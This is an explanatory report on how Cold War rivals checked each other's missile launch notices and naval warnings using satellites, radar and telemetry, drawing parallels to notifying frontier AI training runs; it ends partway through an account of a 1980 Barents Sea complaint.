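# How Cold War Rivals Checked Each Other's Military Notifications, and What This Means for Frontier AI

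## What were notification agreements and national technical means?

Under notification agreements, states tell each other in advance about military activities that a rival could mistake for the start of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union began signing them in 1971. From 1975, almost every European state took part in a parallel series that dealt mainly with army exercises.

A missile test or a military exercise can easily be mistaken for an attack. A long-range missile on a test flight rises from its silo or submarine much as an armed one would, and for the first few minutes officers at an early-warning station see the same rocket plume in either case. An army calls up reservists and moves tanks towards a border whether it is preparing to invade or holding a large exercise. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon of arms control, attributes the danger to this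 resemblance. Each side suspects the worse explanation, and in a crisis a government may decide that it has to strike before it can find out which is true. A message sent beforehand, giving the date and place, provides the other side with an innocent explanation to check the event against.

### Notices, limits and checks

Diplomats class such messages as confidence-building measures (CBMs), which reduce the fear of attack or miscalculation without limiting anyone's weapons. Since the 1980s, European texts have used the longer name "confidence- and security-building measures". Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, takes the addition of "security" as a sign of ambition, since the negotiators wanted the newer measures to be binding and verifiable rather than voluntary like the older ones.

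A treaty that limits weapons restricts the arsenal itself. The *SALT I Interim Agreement* (1972), for instance, barred both superpowers from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A state that announces a test launch still fires that missile and keeps all its others. Darilek calls notification measures "essentially permissive" for this reason, since they allow the activity as long as the state gives notice. The lexicon still classes confidence-building measures (CBMs) as the branch of arms control that works on perceptions, while the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats launch notifications and crisis hotlines as less formal than arms control. The label matters little in practice, but an analyst can count launchers and has no comparable way to measure how far a notice calmed the government that received it.

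Notifying also differs from verifying. A notice is the sender's own account of what it is about to do. The lexicon describes verification as a process of monitoring the other side's activities, analysing the results and determining whether the other side has kept its word. To verify notices, the receiver checks that each notice matches an event at the announced time and place, and that each notifiable event (one that meets the agreed definition or threshold) had a notice. The second check is much more demanding because the receiver has to watch everywhere all the time, not just the announced range on the announced day.

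A notification agreement can exist without verification provisions. The first European measures, agreed at Helsinki in 1975, had none. Darilek explains that they were still worth having because neighbouring states would have found out about the exercises anyway and could check each notice against their own intelligence. But Darilek also suggests that passing information by mutual agreement may have done more for confidence than the details in it. The standard description had changed by 2024, when Zagorski describes military measures of this kind as providing "verified transparency", with inspections and assessment visits alongside the notices.

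Critics of the early CBMs worried that an attacker could announce an exercise, even invite foreign officers to watch it, and then use it to launch an attack. Checking does not fully address this worry, because a satellite photograph would show the tanks in exactly the announced location. A cross-check can establish that a notice is accurate about time, place and size, but the receiver still has to infer the purpose.

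### National technical means

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own instruments for watching another state from outside its territory. The phrase began as a euphemism. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn from declassified files, it covered several kinds of intelligence systems, but mainly the reconnaissance satellites that both superpowers had flown for over a decade without discussing them in public.

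Most of the counting relied on photographic satellites. The American CORONA programme returned its first pictures in August 1960. Its cameras could pick out buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks across huge areas, though without much detail, and from 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, took close-up photographs of selected targets. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. A receiver of notifications needs this kind of evidence that something is absent to say that nobody has skipped a notice.

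CORONA could not detect launches as they happened, however. The satellite dropped its film to Earth in a capsule, and several more days could pass before anyone in Washington looked at it. Infrared satellites and ground radars can detect missiles in flight. Infrared satellites register the heat of a rocket motor; the US Air Force launched the first of its Defense Support Program warning satellites in November 1970, though a malfunction left it in the wrong orbit. Ground radars detect missiles and objects in space at long range.

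The last main kind is the interception of signals. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union recorded this telemetry, as did ships and aircraft under the flight path and, from June 1970, a satellite named RHYOLITE. Telemetry could give an outsider some idea of how well the missile performed, which a photograph of a silo or a flash of heat could not.

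The people who ran these systems had less confidence in them than the negotiators did. Officers of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency in charge of American spy satellites, complained repeatedly during the talks that other agencies were promising too much on their behalf. The difficulty was clear in 1969, when American officials were considering a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads at separate targets. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO pointed out that American reconnaissance satellites also released several objects, namely their film capsules. He considered what an outside observer could measure, including the time and place of release, the weight, the drag in the upper atmosphere and the propulsion, and concluded that none of these distinguished the two kinds of release well enough to define a verifiable ban.

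In Allen's example, each activity left a signature, a physical trace that instruments could detect, but the signatures overlapped. The problem was distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the activity of concern from a permitted one that resembles it. Even an instrument that is excellent at detecting activities can be poor at telling them apart.

### The bargain of 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement covered missile launchers, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty contain the same three paragraphs on verification, almost word for word.

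Under the opening paragraph, each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to assure itself that the other is complying, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Each government collects its own information and draws its own conclusions, without inspectors or shared data. Neither text defines the means. The American side had planned to state on the record that current operating practices could continue, and the Soviet delegation had agreed not to respond. In February 1972 the Soviet delegation changed its mind and said it would reply that the article was adequate by itself. An NRO officer, Major Harold Coyle, speculated that without the statement Moscow might later challenge American satellites, or listening posts in third countries. By contrast, the Department of State (1972), in its letter submitting the agreements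 to Nixon, said the paragraph required no change in how either side operated.

In the next paragraph, each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The Department of State gave the example of a satellite in orbit that one party uses to verify the treaty. Interference was a real concern because the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. Reports in the French press that someone had interfered with an American satellite also led to worry within NATO that the agreement might not ban interference, though the NRO had no sign that it had happened.

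Under the last paragraph, neither party may use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification, but neither has to change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. On a natural reading, the word "deliberate" and the exemption together meant that a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep it, but putting up a new roof to block satellites would be a breach. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed how important this was for submarines being fitted out or at their berths.

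Ambiguous cases went to a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission. One party could raise something its satellites had photographed, and the other could volunteer an explanation. The Commission could also discuss unintended interference with national technical means.

The two secretive governments agreed to be watched partly because neither had to admit inspectors. The State Department's history of the talks, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, describes intensive research into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Reciprocity also helped, because the Soviet Union had its own satellites and its delegation said in informal talks that it wanted to protect them. The vague wording allowed both governments to rely on satellites whose existence they did not publicly admit. In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed an openly acknowledged satellite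 for treaty monitoring, but the proposal was not adopted.

Probably most important, both sides were going to watch each other anyway. Coyle wrote in October 1972 that American intelligence collection would follow the threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". A government that refused the clause would have gained no privacy and would have given up some protection for its own satellites. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them.

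The parties also chose what to limit partly with these instruments in mind. Silos and missile-defence sites are large and fixed in place, whereas missiles on mobile launchers can be moved. An introduction to the *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* records that the United States wanted to ban these mobile missiles because they were hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out.

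The clauses protect instruments only in their role of verifying those two agreements, and they ban only concealment that impedes that verification. They do not oblige a state to leave an army exercise in plain view. In practice, a satellite that is safe from attack while it counts silos is equally safe while it passes over a training ground, so states that received notices also benefited. That benefit was incidental, however, and the notification agreements have to be read separately.

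### The agreements and their channel

The table lists the main agreements of the period. SALT I is absent because it limited weapons.

| Year | Agreement | Parties | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | US, USSR | Advance notice of missile launches that leave national territory towards the other party |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US, USSR | Rules against harassment between ships, and warnings of hazardous activity on the high seas |
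| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | European states, US, Canada | Advance notice of large exercises; observers only if the host chooses to invite them |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | Same group | Binding notice, compulsory invitations to observers, and inspections that the host cannot refuse |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US, USSR | A permanent channel for sending notices |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | US, USSR | Notice of every launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) |
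| 1989 | Strategic exercises agreement | US, USSR | 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year |
| 1990 | Vienna Document | Same group as 1986 | Yearly exchange of data on forces, visits to evaluate the data, and caps on large exercises |

The launch agreements filled gaps one at a time. According to a Federation of American Scientists narrative, the 1971 rule did not cover tests that stayed inside national territory or flew away from the other party. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never came into force, would have added some ICBM launches but no launches from submarines. The 1988 agreement was the first to cover all ICBM launches and all launches from submarines.

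The later bilateral notices travelled through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a proposal by three American senators, Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson, in the early 1980s, when relations were bad and arms talks had stalled. The senators wanted officers of both countries to staff the centres together around the clock. The agreement of September 1987 instead gave each capital its own centre, with direct satellite links that could carry full texts and graphics. These links are separate from the hotline, which is reserved for heads of government, and the centres have no role in managing a crisis. They mainly pass on messages that other agreements require, starting with the launch notices due under the 1971 agreement. The centres deliver notices quickly and in a standard form, but they provide no check on whether the notices are true.

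### The same problem with AI

Governments and researchers now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models, using a period of computation called a training run to produce each one from data. The main input is compute, or computing power, measured in chips or total arithmetic operations. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed borrowing confidence-building measures (CBMs), including notifications, for military uses of AI, but warned that AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer or the combustion engine, rather than a discrete one like the missile.

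A government could announce a training run much as it announces a missile test. According to the common explanation, Cold War rivals believed each other's notices because they could check them with satellites, radars, ships and observers. If that explanation is right, a notice about AI that rivals cannot check may be worth much less than the notices of the 1970s and 1980s. Whether it is right depends on what a notice loses when its receiver cannot check it, which the agreements themselves do not settle.

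## How could a missile launch notice be checked?

A long-range missile launch was probably the easiest notifiable event for a rival to see. The rocket burns for several minutes, hot enough for a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away to detect, and once the engines stop, radar operators can calculate where the warhead will land. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union included no provision for checking launch notices in the agreement on them that they signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988.

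The two governments wrote the launch notice agreement quickly. President Reagan had proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982, for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), and by 1988 both sides had put very similar wording into the draft START treaty. According to *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1988), the Americans suggested in mid-May that the two sides separate this provision from the treaty and sign it at once. The Soviet side agreed on the Sunday before the signing and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. START, which limited weapons and needed an elaborate system of inspections, took another three years.

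### The terms of the 1988 agreement

Article I of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (Federation of American Scientists, 1988) obliges each party to announce any launch of an ICBM or SLBM at least 24 hours ahead, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The sender must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, but need not give the type of missile, the number of dummy warheads, the reason for the test or the hour. The public sometimes learns more than the agreement requires. For a Minuteman III test scheduled for the night of 17 November 2026, the American base at Vandenberg in California published a six-hour launch window, according to Militarnyi's *USA To Test Minuteman III Missile During Trump, Putin, and Xi Jinping* (2026).

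Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. The sender need not send another message if it postpones the launch within those four days or cancels it. This spares both centres repeated corrections when weather or a countdown fault delays a launch. But if the receiver sees no launch on the announced day, it cannot count on the sender to explain whether the launch has been postponed or cancelled.

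Under Article III, the sender names the area for a launch from land. For a launch from a submarine, it can name either a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or only a quadrant of an ocean, which the text defines as a ninety-degree sector with about a quarter of the ocean's area. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometres, about four times the size of the United States. The vagueness protects the submarine, which survives in wartime by staying hidden. If the sender gave a precise launch point a day ahead, the rival's submarine hunters could go there and wait. Naming a body of water narrows the location, though often not by much. Cook (2026), in *Putin Test Fires Nuclear-Capable Missile Amid Dispute Over NATO Phone Call*, reported a Russian launch that October from a submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk, which covers about 1.6 million square kilometres.

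The sender must be more exact about where the warheads will come down, giving coordinates either for the corners of the impact area or for the centre of a circle with a stated radius. But the sender alone decides how big the area is, and a big enough area would include almost any landing point. The sender's main reason to keep it small is that ships and aircraft have to stay out of it.

The agreement does not mention national technical means, inspections or reports after a launch. Article IV provides for consultations "as mutually agreed", so a party that suspects the other of skipping a notice can ask for a meeting, but the other can decline. The negotiators may have left out checking because both governments were already watching each other's missile tests, but no article makes a notice depend on that monitoring. Article V leaves obligations under other agreements unchanged. Under Article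 VI, the agreement has no end date, and either party can leave on 12 months' written notice.

The agreement did extend notification to more launches. The Soviet Union fired most of its test ICBMs overland to the Kamchatka peninsula, so most of its tests never left national territory and needed no notice under the 1971 rule. SALT II would also have exempted single launches of this kind. The United States fires its test ICBMs from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, so under SALT II it would have had to announce practically all of them. The Soviet Union would have had to announce only its multiple launches and its long-range launches into the ocean.

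The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered launches into international waters in any direction. It relied on the ordinary warnings to mariners and airmen, which close an area for a period and, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, need not identify the hazard. Such a warning is enough for a ship's captain to avoid the area, but an intelligence officer may have to guess whether the hazard is a missile or gunnery practice.

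### One launch, seen from each side

Suppose that in 1989 the Soviet Union announces an ICBM test from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, to the Kura range on Kamchatka, about 6,000 kilometres away.

An American infrared satellite would probably detect the launch first. The Air Force had a working Defense Support Program satellite in orbit in 1971. These satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and spin about six times a minute, so the telescope sweeps across the launch site about every ten seconds. After a few sweeps, the operators know the launch time, the launch point to within a few kilometres and the missile's rough direction, so they can already check the first half of the notice. The motors burn out after three to five minutes. The heat then fades, and the satellite can no longer track the missile.

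Radar can then follow it. Once its engines shut off, the missile coasts under gravity, so a few measurements of position and speed are enough to work out where it will land. That makes an attack hard to disguise as this test. A missile bound for North America would leave Baikonur in a more northerly direction and cross the Arctic, which was covered by large American early-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, all in service by 1963. The false notice would gain the attacker a few minutes. The United States also built a radar to study the tests themselves, Cobra Dane, on Shemya Island in the Aleutians, less than 1,000 kilometres from the Kura range. It began operating in 1977.

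Ships and aircraft observed the end of a missile's flight. From the early 1980s the *Observation Island*, a ship with a large radar called Cobra Judy, tracked warheads that fell in the open ocean, and RC-135S aircraft photographed them as they re-entered the atmosphere. A day's notice gives an aircraft plenty of time to get into position but is of little use to a ship, which at 20 knots covers less than 900 kilometres in that time.

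These surveillance flights were also risky. On the night of 1 September 1983, an RC-135 spy plane was flying off Kamchatka, waiting for a Soviet missile test, when a Korean airliner strayed into the same region. Soviet air-defence controllers mistook it for the RC-135, and a fighter shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board.

Meanwhile, listening stations recorded the missile's telemetry, which allowed analysts to estimate the payload's weight and follow the release of warheads. The United States had lost its best-placed stations for Baikonur launches, in northern Iran, in the 1979 revolution, and had to reconstruct the early part of the flight from data collected elsewhere. Time and place are enough to confirm a launch notice, but telemetry helps identify the kind of missile fired, which the 1988 notice does not specify.

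The Soviet Union had weaker instruments for checking American notices. Its Oko early-warning satellites first flew in 1972 but entered full service only in 1982, according to Pavel Podvig's 2002 history of the Russian early-warning system. Each satellite followed a long elliptical orbit and could observe the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four. Their designers pointed them across the edge of the Earth so that a rocket plume would stand out against black space. From that angle they could observe silos in the American interior, but they gave no useful coverage of the oceans where American submarines patrolled.

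Soviet radar coverage also had a gap, towards the north-east and the Pacific. The Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk to close it, but the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar's inland location violated the treaty.

For American submarine tests, the Soviet side depended a good deal on intelligence ships, which waited off Florida and near the ocean impact areas. The ships could start from the public warnings to mariners. Without a ship nearby, Moscow could hardly check a notice that named a quarter of the Atlantic. The Soviet government still accepted the agreement, which had identical terms for both sides. Russia's satellite coverage later got worse. Its last Oko satellites stopped working in 2014, and it did not launch the first replacement until November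 2015. For most of the time between, Russia had no warning satellites, but the two countries continued to exchange launch notices.

### What a receiver can conclude

A receiver has two pieces of information, whether a notice arrived and whether its own instruments picked up a launch.

| | The receiver detects a launch | The receiver detects nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The sender gave notice** | If time, launch area and direction match, the notice was accurate. The payload and the purpose remain open. | The sender postponed or cancelled, the missile failed early, or the instruments missed it. |
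| **The sender gave no notice** | An attack, a breach, a launch outside the agreement, a notice that went astray or a false alarm. | Probably nothing happened. How sure the receiver can be depends on how much its instruments cover. |

When an announced launch appears on schedule, the receiving country confirms the notice and can also test its own equipment. Its crews know roughly when and where to look, so they can find out how quickly they detect a real missile.

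An announced launch that never appears is much harder to interpret. Article II doesn't require the sender to report a cancellation, so when the notice lapses after four days, the receiver may still not know what happened. Launches fail often enough to matter. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) counts at least three failed attempts to test Russia's Sarmat ICBM between its two successful flights of April 2022 and May 2026. A missile that explodes in or just above its silo may show up as a brief flash, or as damage that a photographic satellite finds days later. An officer watching only for a missile in flight could not tell such a failure from an unannounced cancellation.

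Another weakness of the four-day rule is that a government could keep sending notices while rarely launching, so that an innocent explanation is always on file. The agreement doesn't prohibit this, and a receiver could only ask for consultations. No public record suggests that either side tried it, and the missile's direction would still reveal an attack.

On most days there is no notice and no launch, and how much the receiver can conclude from seeing nothing depends on its instruments. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an unannounced test in the coming month at one in ten. If the instruments detect 99 per cent of launches, a month without a sighting lowers the chance that one took place to about one in 900. If they detect only half, it lowers the chance to about one in 19. In 1988, Washington's ability to detect submarine launches was far closer to 99 per cent than Moscow's was.

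The dangerous case is a launch that is detected without a notice. The better both sides keep the agreement, the more alarming such a launch becomes, because a routine test is a less likely explanation. An unannounced Soviet ICBM launch from Baikonur was ordinary before 1988, but afterwards it meant that something had gone wrong.

### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Oko system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had reported a false alarm to his superiors without being certain it was one. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust a system that had been in service for about a year, and the ground radars showed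 nothing. The alarm was indeed false, because the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Stanislav Petrov did not rely on launch notices when he judged the 1983 warning to be a false alarm. Most launches did not have to be announced then, so the absence of a notice meant little. Even under the 1988 rule, he could have concluded only that no American test was due, which would have left attack and false alarm as the main possibilities. A second kind of sensor, radar, helped because it works on a different principle from an infrared telescope, so a cloud that looks like a missile to the telescope does not produce a radar echo like a missile's.

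On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators on the Kola peninsula saw a large rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American missile submarines could operate. It looked something like a single Trident missile, which an attacker might fire first to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, as planned.

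Norway had told Russia and other neighbours about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice reportedly never reached the radar crews. Analysts disagree about how serious the episode was, and some think the Russian command system handled it much as its designers intended. Even if they are right, the notice didn't help the crews identify the launch, though it was accurate and their radar detected the launch clearly.

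The 1988 agreement would not have applied, since Norway was not a party and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. In 2000 Washington and Moscow tried to fill some of these gaps. They agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers of both countries would share warning data. They also agreed to notify each other of space launches, and to send messages after launches as well as before them. Neither plan came into operation. The centre would have given Russian officers some of the coverage their own satellites lacked, and the messages after launches would have helped with announced launches that nobody saw.

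In 1983 and 1995, the crews needed to identify a signal on a screen, not check whether a notice was true. A launch notice is useful largely because it helps identify such signals, and it can do so even when the receiver has no good way to check the notice.

### Telemetry under START

START I, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, required much more checking of launches. Its parties had to announce every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, including launches that used such a missile to carry an object into the upper atmosphere or space. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notice had to give the test's telemetry frequencies, the type of modulation (the way the signal carries the data) and whether the test would use encryption or encapsulation, in addition to the date and areas that the 1988 agreement already required. Encapsulation means recording the measurements on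 board and recovering the recording after the flight, so that an eavesdropper has no signal to intercept.

With those details, a foreign listening station knew in advance where to tune its receivers. The treaty also required the testing country to broadcast its measurements during the flight and, with limited exceptions, barred it from encrypting or encapsulating them. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them. These rules settled a long dispute over encryption. Soviet engineers had begun encrypting telemetry in the 1970s. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two governments argued over how much was allowed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of exceeding the limit.

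Verifying START I required telemetry because the treaty limited what missiles could carry, and a government has to know how a missile performs to count its warheads or estimate its payload. Telemetry tapes that arrive weeks later don't help a crew worried about a surprise attack. So the most thorough checking of missile tests grew out of the limits on weapons, and launch notices had already worked for several years without telemetry.

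### The agreement after New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I, kept a smaller exchange of telemetry, on no more than five launches a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The following month, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Moscow had stopped all exchanges of information under the treaty but would keep following the 1988 agreement, according to Interfax's *Russian-U.S. Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 still valid*. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that he would not say whether this covered every test Russia had previously had to announce. In June he said the United States would also keep sending notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023). In December 2024, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile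 forces, said both sides give 24 hours' notice of the date, launch place and impact area, in nearly the words of Article I of the 1988 agreement, according to Deccan Herald's *Russia, US warn each other about planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles* (2024).

A month before Karakayev spoke, Russia had used the same channel to warn of an attack. On 21 November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik's range is too short for the 1988 agreement to apply, but officials in both capitals said that Moscow had warned Washington shortly beforehand through the risk reduction centres. The Kremlin's spokesman said the warning came 30 minutes before the launch. Russia was about to attack another country and wanted Washington to understand that the United States was not the target. Critics of the early notification measures had worried about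 a different case, in which an attacker would pass off an attack as an exercise.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that the parties were no longer bound by obligations under that treaty, and did not mention the 1988 agreement. Legally, it did not need to mention it, because the 1988 agreement is separate from New START and has no end date. The expiry ended the telemetry exchange, the inspections and New START's ban on interfering with national technical means. The required contents of a launch notice are again those set in 1988.

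Russia and the United States seem to have kept exchanging launch notices. SpaceWar reported that when Russia tested the Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States. In August, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also described both countries as carrying out the 1988 agreement. Most of the direct testimony comes from Russian officials, but it would be odd for them to invent a two-way exchange that Washington could deny the same day. Outsiders could also check some details of the Sarmat test without a satellite. Liang describes how analysts used Russian safety announcements to work out that the missile had probably flown from the Yasny base in the Orenburg region to Kura.

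The public dispute in 2026 was about China, which has no such agreement with the United States. In July it tested a submarine-launched missile that, according to Taiwanese sources, came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice, though the test still worried them. Nobody accused China of hiding the test, but the State Department complained that its notice had come only a few hours ahead and with too little detail.

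On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice, including the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. It also calls on them to issue clear warnings to ships and aircraft, including for the expected landing areas. In some ways this goes further than the 1988 agreement, which does not cover ordinary space rockets or ask for the class of missile. Like that agreement, the statement contains nothing on verification.

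The statement cites the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement in which 145 countries share launch notices, as one way to do this. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the Code encourages early notice but sets no deadline. China does not belong to the Code, and its ambassador in Geneva dismissed the appeal as political. He said China's notices were voluntary, so neither its past practice nor the Code bound it to send more.

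Russia also rejected the appeal. *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the foreign ministry as calling the demands legally untenable and muddled in substance. The ministry did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States. It thought Washington and its allies were addressing states with which they have no such arrangement.

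In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

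## How were rules and warnings at sea checked?

At sea, the two sides seldom had to check whether an incident had happened, because both were usually present. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement deals mainly with encounters between American and Soviet (now Russian) ships and aircraft. The two sides argued about who had behaved badly, and their navies raised these disputes at a private meeting once a year.

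### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet and sent it where American ships operated. Crews got in each other's way on purpose. Ships bumped one another, aircraft flew low over decks, and both made mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that made several close passes by the American carrier *Essex* on 25 May 1968 and crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing everyone on board. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer *Walker* as it tried to stop them disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*.

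The United States had proposed talks that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* lists two more serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971. The talks opened in Moscow in October 1971 and ended in Washington the following May. Naval staffs did most of the work out of public view and needed only two sessions of nine days each. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements.

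During the talks, the Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of good conduct. The historian Richard Moss, in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that a deal was possible only because the Soviet side gave way, on the promise that the two could return to the question. The agreement set up a committee to study whether fixed distances would work, but the parties never adopted any. Without an agreed minimum, a radar recording that shows a ship came within 500 metres of another can't prove that it came too close.

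### The rules of conduct

Most of the agreement is rules for crews. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or interfere with its ships while they launch aircraft or take on supplies. They must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, fire objects towards them, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution, and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.

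The agreement also lets a ship follow a rival's fleet to spy on it, provided that the ship keeps a safe distance and avoids "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". Both navies wanted to keep watching each other, so they regulated how their ships did it.

Other rules require ships within sight of each other to use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and to warn others when submarines are exercising nearby. During the first year, the two navies worked out a special set of signals so that captains without a common language could explain their intentions. A captain who sends such a signal is giving an innocent explanation in advance, as with a launch notice, but the receiver can check it within minutes by watching which way the other ship turns.

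The rules do not cover encounters between submerged submarines. Smith says the United States insisted on this but does not say why. A likely reason is that American submarines were secretly following Soviet ones, and captains who had to signal or keep a set distance would have had to reveal their presence.

The first year's meetings also led to a protocol, which the two governments signed in Washington on 22 May 1973. In it, each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

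### The duty to warn

Article VI contains the agreement's only real notification duty. Each side must announce any action on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as gunnery or a missile landing. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) gives the required notice as at least three to five days, though the agreement's wording includes "as a rule", which allows for shorter notice.

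The warning goes out over the ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, so ships of every flag in the region receive it. It need not name the hazard, for example when a missile will be launched into the sea. A rival can still send a ship or an aircraft to find out, because the warning does not legally close the high seas to anyone.

If nothing happens in the announced area, observers on a nearby ship cannot tell whether an exercise was cancelled or the warning was only meant to keep others away. A missing warning is easier to deal with than a missing launch notice. Warnings are required to protect people who might be in the area, so a breach that endangers anyone nearly always has a witness. Unannounced firing into an empty sea may go unnoticed, but it endangers nobody.

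### Witnesses on both ships

When a destroyer and a cruiser from rival navies pass too close, officers on both bridges are watching, both ships log their course and speed, and someone usually has a camera. Each navy can then compare its rival's complaint with its own record of the same minutes. Neither could check a photograph from the other's satellite this way.

A navy that complains of a violation has to collect its own evidence. In a March 2022 order, *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, Vice Admiral William Merz told U.S. Navy commands that photograph or film encounters with Russian forces to also assess each encounter for violations, and reminded them that they had 15 days to report any they found. He complained that crews were reporting too few incidents, which weakened the American position at the annual consultations. He also pointed out that some violations cannot be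 filmed, such as a simulated attack from beyond visual range. The target then has to rely on its own sensors, and the attacker can more easily deny what it was doing.

### A complaint from the Barents Sea

Under the agreement, complaints go through the naval attachés, who represent each navy at its embassy in the other capital. Any complaints still unresolved go to the annual review, which alternates between Washington and Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how one set of complaints followed this route.

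In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April.

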